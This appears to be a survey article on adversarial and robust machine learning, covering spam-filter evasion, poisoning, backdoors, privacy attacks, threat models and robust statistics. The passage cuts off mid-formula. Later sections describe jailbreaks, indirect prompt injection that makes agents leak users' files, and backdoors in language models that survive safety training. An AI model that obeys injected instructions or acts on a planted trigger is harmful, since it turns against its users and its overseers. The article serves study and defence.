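# Adversarial and Robust Machine Learning: What Each Field Studies and How to Follow the Research

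## Machine learning errors and the origins of the two fields

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Robust machine learning studies models whose performance stays stable under a specified kind of change, hostile or not. The two fields overlap heavily and have separate names mostly for historical reasons. The term "adversarial" comes from computer security, where researchers in the early 2000s watched spammers learn to beat email filters. "Robust" goes back to statisticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who worried that a few bad measurements could spoil a calculation. Deep neural networks, models with many layers of simple numerical units, brought both groups to the same problem in the 2010s.

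### A spam filter and two ways it goes wrong

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from examples, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. Many models are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter is a classifier with two classes, spam and legitimate mail. To build one, an engineer gathers emails that people have already labelled and gives most of them, the training data, to a learning algorithm. The engineer keeps the rest as test data, to check how well the finished filter sorts emails that weren't used to train it.

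Training is a search for the rule that makes the smallest errors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set it out in the standard way. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how wrong the model's output f(x) is when the true label is y, and the number is zero when the two agree. The learning algorithm picks, from some family F of candidate functions, the one with the smallest total loss over the training set S:

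$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In most modern models, f contains a great many adjustable numbers. The algorithm finds good values for them using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number changes. It adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An attacker can hold the filter fixed and use the same calculus on the input to find which change to an email would lower its spam score fastest.

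Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right. It counts all errors equally, but for a spam filter, losing a real email is worse than letting an advertisement through. The programmer Paul Graham built a statistical spam filter before learning that two papers had tried the approach in 1998. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he writes that the better of the two earlier filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives (legitimate messages flagged as spam), which he says is why hardly anyone was using it.

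A test score predicts future performance only if future mail resembles the mail in the test. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity. It means that future data follow the same distribution as the training data, so, roughly, each kind of input appears as often as before.

Now suppose that the owner of the mailbox leaves a school to work for a pharmacy. Drug names, until then a near-certain sign of spam, start to appear in ordinary orders, and the filter throws the orders away, though nobody meant any harm. Or suppose that spammers notice their messages are being blocked and change the wording. The filter's errors might look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Retraining on recent mail should fix the pharmacy problem, but spammers respond to retraining by changing their wording again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made this distinction in *Adversarial Classification*.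 They noted that learning methods already existed for "concept drift" (data that change over time), but that those methods did not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

### The security line

Graham writes in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can try to get past a word-counting filter in only two ways, by adding innocent words or by using fewer incriminating ones. Spammers were trying both. Adding random dictionary words did little to help them, because a random word is about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail.

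Graham was right about random words, but John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, found a way to choose more effective ones and described it at a conference at MIT in early 2004. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each copy with a fixed number of random words added, according to the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually identified the words that helped messages get through.

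Dalvi and colleagues, at the University of Washington, modeled the contest as a formal game the same year. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence for or against spam, adds the pieces up and compares the total with a threshold. The adversary incurs a penalty for each change to a message and looks for the set of changes with the smallest penalty that brings the total below the threshold. If that penalty exceeds the value of a delivered message, the adversary leaves the message alone, since a spammer gains nothing from an email so heavily edited that it no longer sells the product. The filter then chooses its best response. A full equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, was generally too hard to compute, so the researchers limited each side to one move. In their spam experiments, the filter that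 anticipated an adversary could do far better than an ordinary one.

They also assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's inner workings, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker sees only the filter's verdicts on messages. They proved that this attacker can still find a nearly optimal way to evade a linear classifier with a manageable number of queries. Linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, add up weighted evidence. If the features are yes-or-no facts such as "contains this word", and every change costs the same, the attacker can find a message that needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. With yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given word matters to the filter can be computationally intractable. The attack works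 without reconstructing the filter, so keeping a filter's workings secret was evidently weaker protection than it had seemed.

Barreno and colleagues then widened the question from spam to intrusion detection, the monitoring of network traffic for break-ins, and sorted the possible attacks into types, including attacks on the training data. They observed that a system that keeps retraining to follow changing conditions gives an opponent the chance to steer it, so retraining is not an easy remedy for the pharmacy. A 2008 paper studied SpamBayes, a filter in real use, and found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it useless. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, forwarded the abstract to the filter's mailing list and commented that the idea resembled one from 2004 and that Mason had not seen spammers using it. Researchers in this field have often demonstrated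 attacks before real attackers used them.

Until then, the theory of evasion had mostly covered linear classifiers and closely related models, so researchers could still hope that more complicated models would resist attack. Work from 2013 removed much of that hope. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, the date of the online copy) used gradients to alter malicious inputs until a classifier labelled them harmless. The method applies to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input, including neural networks. They tried it on detectors of malware in PDF files and evaded them easily. They also noticed that simply following the gradient may produce inputs unlike any real file, for which the classifier's score means little, so they added a term that favours altered files resembling known legitimate ones.

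### The statistical line

Statisticians studied robustness without an opponent in mind. According to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), the word "robustness" seems to have entered their literature in a 1953 article by George Box. Box asked whether common statistical tests still worked when the data did not follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and thought this mattered more in practice than maximizing a test's power.

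John Tukey's 1960 paper on "contaminated" distributions showed that a few unusual observations can undermine a standard method. Tukey mixed a normal distribution with a small share of a second one that had the same centre but was three times as wide, then compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the centre). On perfectly normal data, the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient, so textbooks recommended the standard deviation. But the mean deviation becomes more efficient once about two observations in a thousand come from the wider distribution, because the standard deviation squares every distance and a handful of extreme values can dominate the sum.

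Tukey was concerned with departures from normality that nobody would spot by looking at the data, such as two odd values in a thousand. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes his phrase for them, "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality". Huber credits Tukey's paper with making clear, if only implicitly, that robustness is a problem of stability: a negligible departure from the assumptions should have a negligible effect on the answer. Huber and Frank Hampel worked out the mathematics during the 1960s, and Huber's version let the contaminating share of the data follow any distribution. In principle that covers sabotage, though the literature dealt with measurement errors.

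Statisticians disagreed early on about what "robustness" meant. Huber recalls that Box once joked to Tukey at a meeting that he had invented the term and could define it however he wanted. Tukey considered robustness a property of the procedure, usually achieved by trimming extreme observations or giving them less weight, while Box thought the analyst should leave the data alone and make the model robust. Machine learning has not settled on a definition either. Freiesleben and Grote's *Beyond generalization* (2023) reports that "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks.

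Another source was robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions that depend on uncertain quantities. It picks the option whose worst result, over a stated range of possibilities, is the least bad. The method is the same whether the worst case comes from the weather or an attacker, so it moved easily into security. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues cited earlier "min-max" methods, which fit a classifier against the most damaging changes an attacker could make. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2023 overview, Vorobeychik formulates learning a robust model as a problem of this kind.

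Tukey's problem lay within the data at hand, whereas research on distribution shift concerns differences between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. Freiesleben and Grote collect several cases, including a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that relied on incidental marks at the edges of the images, which another hospital's images might well lack. Another model graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the pictures because the clinics had taken them in poor light. The filter that discarded the pharmacy's orders is another example. Methods for drifting data existed by 2004, but the studies of natural shift that Freiesleben and Grote cite at the outset date from 2020 and 2021, so distribution shift as an organised line of work with its own benchmarks is younger than the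 spam papers.

### Where the lines met

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small to see could alter the answers of deep networks, which were by then the best available classifiers of photographs. Most people had assumed this could not happen. (The paper came out as a preprint, a version put online before peer review, in December 2013 and at a conference in 2014, so citations give either year.) Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a wrong label. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, the changes were practically invisible, and the network labelled every altered picture in their published sample an ostrich.

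Szegedy and colleagues tested random noise and designed changes on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Changes designed for a particular network, at about a sixteenth of that size, reduced its accuracy to zero. The altered images also fooled other networks, though less reliably. When the researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digits, images altered to fool one fooled the other 5.9% of the time. With somewhat larger alterations, the figure was 43%, compared with under 3% for random noise of equal size.

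Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples", but they treated the finding as a failure of stability. They calculated how far each layer of a network could magnify a small disturbance, and fed altered digits back into training to reduce ordinary test errors. Their paper describes no attacker, and none of its 13 references is about security. Their concern was much closer to Tukey's than to the spam researchers', although they cited neither. But a security researcher could read the same result as an evasion attack of the kind that Biggio and colleagues had just described, and both fields have studied the subject ever since.

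Researchers still disagree about when adversarial machine learning began. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that the field started in 2014. They trace it to 2004, regard the doctored spam of that period as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and hold that the deep-network researchers were rediscovering known phenomena. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early follow-up to the Szegedy paper, agrees in part, noting that people had taken the weakness for a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". The credit has hardly shifted, though, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still attributes the first observation to Szegedy and colleagues. That is fair in the narrow sense that nobody could see the changes to their pictures, while anyone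 who opened a padded spam email could see the padding. But 2004 is a much better date for when people began to study attacks on learned models.

Whoever deserves the credit, the images drew many researchers to the subject. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on it in two years, and Vorobeychik says the field has spread since the mid-2010s from spam and malware to computer vision, text and the analysis of networks. In the 2020s much of the attention moved to language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a system that gives a language model tools, such as a browser or an email account, and lets it carry out a task over many steps. Attacks on these systems have new names, including jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developer forbids, and prompt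 injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads so that it acts against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard both as instances of the problem the field had already studied for a decade, but they see one practical difference. Against image classifiers, algorithms that needed little computation found attacks far better than any person could. Researchers at first used the same algorithms on language models, but the results were disappointing, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely did better. Nasr and colleagues also complain that many developers of new defences test them only on fixed collections of old attacks. Attacks that never change are easier to stop, but Dalvi and colleagues had explained in 2004 why spammers should be expected to rewrite their messages.

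## Adversarial machine learning: what it studies

The distinguishing feature of adversarial machine learning is an opponent with a goal. Spammers, unlike the pharmacy's customers, choose their next message with the filter in mind. Huang and colleagues, quoted in the survey *Security Matters* (2018), define the field by this opponent alone, as the study of machine learning that works against "an adversarial opponent".

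The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of the field in March 2025 as report AI 100-2 E2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves ordinary computer intrusions, such as breaking into the server that runs a spam filter, to other taxonomies. It also excludes models that are merely inaccurate.

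Vorobeychik points out that strategic classification, the study of how people adjust to a decision rule, uses nearly the same equations as adversarial machine learning, so the mathematics alone does not separate the two fields. A typical case in strategic classification is a college applicant who pays for test preparation to get past an admissions algorithm. The applicant, unlike an attacker, isn't malicious, but this difference can be small, since a spammer also just wants a result, the sale, and doesn't care about the filter's errors.

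### The threat model

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence is supposed to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a defence without one can't be tested properly. For example, if a filter's owner claims only that it "resists attack", a critic could trivially refute the claim by rewriting the filter's code, and the owner could dismiss any other attack as unfair.

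Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what the attack damages. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it produce outputs that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the 1880s. Under it, designers publish the design and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less, but the reverse is not true.

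Capability covers what the attacker can change: some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs the model receives in use. Many attackers can only send queries and read the answers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also ask which input the attacker starts from and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

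Here is a full threat model for a word-counting spam filter at a mail provider, with invented figures:

- Goal: to get an advertisement into inboxes. This is an integrity attack in one direction only, since the spammer gains nothing when the filter discards real mail. Any wording will do if readers can still understand the offer and place an order.
- Knowledge: the spammer knows that the filter adds up evidence from words, but not how much weight each word carries. The spammer has accounts with the same provider and can see which test messages reach the inbox.
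- Capability: the spammer writes the whole message and can add, drop or misspell any word. The provider closes an account after 1,000 test messages. The spammer can't touch the filter's code, supplies at most one in 1,000 of its training messages and doesn't choose their labels.
- Order of play: the provider releases a filter, the spammer responds, and the provider retrains the filter every week.
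- Success: the spammer wins if more than 1% of a mailing arrives, because a smaller share doesn't cover the costs. The provider has to stay below that figure while discarding no more than one real message in 10,000.

Changing any of these items could change whether the filter is judged robust. It might withstand this spammer but fail against a former employee who remembers the weights. The 2008 attack on SpamBayes falls outside this threat model because that attacker supplied more of the training messages than the model allows and wanted the filter to block legitimate mail.

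### Evasion and poisoning

NIST separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Predictive systems still dominated industrial use in early 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues. These are the main families in their taxonomy:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
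| Evasion | Control of an input, often with queries | A wrong answer on that input | Predictive |
| Poisoning | Control of some training data or of the model | Worse answers in general, or on chosen inputs | Both |
| Backdoor | Control of training data and of later inputs | A chosen answer whenever a trigger appears | Both |
| Membership inference | Queries | Knowledge of who is in the training data | Both |
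| Model extraction | Queries | A copy of the model, or facts about it | Both |
| Direct prompting | Queries | Forbidden content or hidden instructions | Generative |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of material the model reads | Actions or leaks that harm the user | Generative |

In an evasion attack, training is over and the attacker alters an input x. Write θ for the numbers the model has learned, y for the true label and ℓ for the loss. In Vorobeychik's formulation, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer looks for the change δ that solves

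$$\max_{\delta:\ c(\delta) \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y)$$

The function c(δ) measures the size of the change, and the perturbation bound ε is the limit on that size. The attacker changes only the input, and θ stays fixed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer puts that answer in place of y and minimises the loss. For images, c(δ) is often the largest change to any pixel value. A bound of 8/255 then means that no colour channel of any pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

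A linear classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, about the number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker increases each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and decreases each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change raises the score, and together they raise it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.12.

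There is no such shortcut for deep networks. Finding the worst change within the bound is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Attackers instead approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value that has strayed back inside the bound, and repeats. If the attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it from the model's outputs, or design the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

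Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Vorobeychik writes it as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker replaces the dataset D with a tampered version D′ and solves

$$\max_{D'} \ U(\theta(D')) - c(D, D') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(D') \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{d \in D'} \ell(d, \theta)$$

In the first part, U is the value of the resulting model to the attacker, and c(D, D′) is the cost of the tampering. The second part is the defender's ordinary training on the tampered data. This problem is usually much harder than evasion, because the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from each possible dataset. To judge even one dataset exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it.

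Real tampering can be cruder. The 2008 attack on the SpamBayes spam filter filled spam with long runs of words that occur in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as evidence of spam and then discarded legitimate messages. In the formula, U would be the amount of legitimate mail lost.

That kind of damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice, since it changes the answers on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model respond to a trigger. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The network learned to give the new label to any later picture that contained the patch. Testers without the trigger could easily miss a backdoor, because the model can behave normally on everything else.

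### Attacks that leave the answers correct

In membership inference, the attacker has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, membership may reveal a diagnosis. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average training loss. A more refined attack, LiRA, trains several models with the record and several without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more closely.

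The model does slightly better on this record than it would on a new one, which reveals that the person's data was used in training. This happens even though the record is genuine and the model may well label it correctly.

Model extraction, or model stealing, also relies on the model's correct answers. The attacker queries an online service and uses the replies to reconstruct the model or train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact copying is impossible and that even producing a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard. Despite these general limits, researchers have stolen usable models of several kinds from online services. A copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also compute gradients on it, which makes evading the original easier.

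Adversarial robustness, the ability to stay correct against the worst permitted input, therefore covers only part of the field. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy and still reveal who was in its training data. The defences differ too. Differential privacy, which provably limits how much any one record can affect the result, restricts membership inference by definition but gives no guarantee against model extraction. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, list the six attacks that researchers have studied most. Three of them (model stealing, membership inference and property inference, which uncovers general facts about the training data) can succeed even if the model never makes a wrong prediction. Vassilev and colleagues note that people often call resistance to all of these attacks "robustness",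 which is a looser use of the term.

### Generative models and misuse

Many of the same attacks work on generative models, and attackers sometimes have more opportunities to use them. Developers collect training text from so many websites that an attacker may be able to buy some of the web addresses listed in a dataset and change the content there. Backdoors in a language model can survive later training, including safety training.

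The new attacks are possible because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. Someone who controls the data can therefore slip in instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which an intruder types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. NIST calls the attack direct prompting when the attacker is the model's user, and indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in a web page or document that someone else's model reads. An indirect injection can damage availability, integrity or privacy, for instance by making an assistant pass on a user's private files.

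NIST adds a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse, which covers jailbreaks. A jailbroken chatbot still works, nobody has stolen anything from it, and its user gets what they asked for. The harm falls on the people affected by what the user does next. Someone who can alter the model's parameters may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove its tendency to refuse. The evasion formula fits misuse poorly, because a request for forbidden content has no true label y and people disagree about which outputs count as a success.

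### Do real attackers behave this way?

Gilmer and colleagues examined the research on small image changes and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model misclassifies it. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Malware authors can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its job. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

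Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within the limit it was designed for, which let each pixel value change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, leaving the digit readable, and typically needed six queries to find an error. A second attack altered only the background and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The defence wasn't designed to withstand such changes, so neither attack strictly broke it, but it would have been useless against real uploads.

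One simple attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others on this point and wrote in the paper that, for security, it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *a* percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by *b* points, and a share *p* of inputs are attacks. The defence raises overall accuracy when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). For one defence in the paper, this threshold was 7.1%. A photo app is unlikely to face that many attacks, but a spam filter might face more.

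*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looks at evidence from industry. Its title grew out of a 2022 seminar where several practitioners remarked that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for web pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about in one month, which numbered about 9,000 according to their slides (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600). Most looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small group of the rest, the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

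This is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but not a good way to look for attackers who compute gradients, because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A skilled evasion attack aims to make the detector confident and wrong, so a page that succeeded would not have been in the sample. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

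Their other evidence concerns the system around the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques, and it returns its verdict after a delay. An attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from each attempt. The attacker's time and money also matter. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, but a count of queries leaves out that extra time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

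Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems. Each of the six standard attacks was possible in at least some of the respondents' systems, but researchers often assumed too much access. Companies tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or to give them no access at all. Papers on poisoning assumed control of more training data than outsiders usually have, and papers on black-box attacks assumed too many queries. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through personal contacts and online communities. The questions about threat models covered who had access rather than who had used it, so the survey is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of what attackers do.

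Black-box attacks may also be weaker than their published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks were less successful in its own tests against commercial cloud services, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

Carlini and colleagues accept that strictly bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a model that fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. On this view, resisting bounded attacks is necessary for security but not sufficient. The argument is convincing for images, since an attacker who can change a picture in any way can also change it slightly.

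The case for numerical bounds is much weaker for data in tables. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on such data and explains why. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application alters one entry but makes it a different application. Raising someone's mortgage without raising their total debt produces a record that a bank's checks should reject. If a model failed only on records that no attacker could submit, the failure would matter little. Network traffic has similar constraints, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

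The other main argument for studying bounded attacks is that researchers can work with them, because a precise bound lets them compare results and disprove each other's claims. Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed the bounded problem in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that solutions to it would help with harder ones. By 2018 that hadn't happened. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions were trained directly to do well on the measure and didn't seem to carry over to other threat models. Passing the bounded test is therefore only weak evidence that an image classifier is robust, though failing it is still a bad sign.

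The worst case is also worth studying when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone searching for it might find it.

An attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without them who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is the same search as a gradient-based attack with less guidance. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that unsophisticated attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. If so, the fact that real attackers don't use gradients offers little reassurance, though it should affect which defences a company buys first.

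Recorded incidents support that reading, since nothing in the accounts suggests that the attackers computed gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Attackers also sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that shares data on malicious files, to make it misclassify the whole ransomware family.

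The dated cases in that list run from 2016 to 2022, so they are weak evidence about the systems of 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still stated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no newer evidence.

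The complaint about gradients applies much less to language models. Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people are better than algorithms at attacking these models, so researchers increasingly study attacks that an ordinary user could type. The complaint about costs still applies. Someone who plants instructions in a web page needs an agent to read the page, follow the instructions and have access to something worth stealing.

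## Robust machine learning: what it studies

Calling a model robust means little until we say what should stay stable and which changes the model should withstand. A spam filter might cope well when its owner takes a job at a pharmacy but badly when a spammer changes wording, or the other way round. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" in *Lost in Vagueness*, their study of what the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires. They report that the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but gives no metrics or thresholds. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no model can do because every model performs badly on some data.

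Choosing which measure of performance should hold up also takes some thought. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, and hiding a few harmless ones does little damage. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms from its detection system. If a blurry camera lowers both systems' accuracy by five percentage points, the damage depends on which errors became more common.

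### A definition with four blanks

The definition that Freiesleben and Grote proposed in 2023 has four blanks to fill in. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the mix of images the model receives. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust if no change in the domain moves it further than the tolerance allows. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

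$$d\big(T,\ T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

Here d measures the distance between the target's normal value and its value after the change. The *do* comes from the study of causality and means that someone sets M to m, rather than looking for cases where M happens to equal m. Suppose sicker patients tend to go to a hospital with an old scanner. Comparing that hospital's error rate with another's would mix the effects of the scanner and the patients, while *do* refers to changing only the scanner.

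The X-ray model that relied on marks at the edges of images and the eye-disease model that struggled in badly lit Thai clinics both fit this form. So does a third case that Freiesleben and Grote describe, a model that estimates whether loan applicants will default. It treats different social groups fairly at first. After a few months, privileged applicants have learned to game it, and the model charges marginalised groups higher interest. One way to fill in the blanks is:

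| Case | Target | Modifier | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Accuracy of the diagnosis | Where the images come from | Hospitals whose images lack the marks |
| Eye clinics | Share of pictures the model can grade | Lighting | Conditions in ordinary clinics |
| Loans | Fairness between groups | Applicants' behaviour | Ways of gaming the model |

In the loan case, using the model causes the change. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new applicants, but applicants can then adapt to the retrained model. A stable point, where the model predicts well and its predictions cause no further shift, exists only under very demanding conditions.

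The tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a model that supports doctors' decisions much less leeway than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an X-ray model is right 94% of the time at its home hospital, that the domain is three other hospitals, and that the tolerance is 3 percentage points. At those hospitals, the model is right 93%, 92% and 88% of the time. Its average drop of 3 points is within the tolerance, but it isn't robust, because its accuracy fell by 6 points at one hospital. Uncertainty quantification, which estimates how uncertain a prediction or result is, instead weights each scenario by its likelihood, so a large drop at one hospital might barely affect the result if that scenario is improbable.

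Under a literal reading of the formula, a model that does much *better* than usual in good light also fails the test, because d is a distance. In practice, people who use the definition presumably count only drops in performance.

Attacks can also target the methods that explain a model's decisions to its users, rather than the model's accuracy. Researchers have made several popular methods give any explanation they wanted by altering a model only in regions where there are no data.

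### Robust statistics

Robust statistics, the oldest strand, deals with flaws that enter the data before analysis. For example, five readings of the same quantity, 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, have a mean of 10 and a median (the middle value) of 10. If a recording error turns one of the 10s into 1000, the mean rises to 208 but the median stays at 10.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest share of the data that has to be corrupt before the estimate can become arbitrarily bad. For the mean of n readings it is 1/n, since one corrupt value can move the mean by any amount. For the median of these five readings it is 3/5, because with only two corrupt values the median always lies within the range of the genuine ones.

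The median makes little use of the exact values of the other readings, which is wasteful when the data are clean. Huber's estimator of 1964 is a compromise. It chooses the value θ that minimises the total of a loss ρ over the readings, where t is the gap between θ and a reading:

$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 & \text{if } |t| < k \\ k|t| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & \text{if } |t| \ge k \end{cases}$$

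The penalty for a gap grows with its square up to the cut-off k, as it does for the mean, and only linearly beyond k. With k = 1, the estimate for the spoiled readings is about 10.3, and it would be the same if the bad reading were a million.

The theory also has to specify how the data can be corrupted. In Huber's model, the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution, H can be any distribution, and ε is the share of bad data. A more recent model assumes an opponent who inspects the finished sample and replaces up to a share ε of it with any values, which is close to a poisoning attack.

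### Distributionally robust optimisation

Many failures happen later, when the training data were fine but the world has moved on. Plain robust optimisation would prepare for the worst single outcome in some range. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review, explains that this can be far too cautious, because it treats every outcome in the range alike. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for the worst *distribution* instead. In the notation of Blanchet and colleagues, slightly simplified:

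$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}(\hat{P})}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

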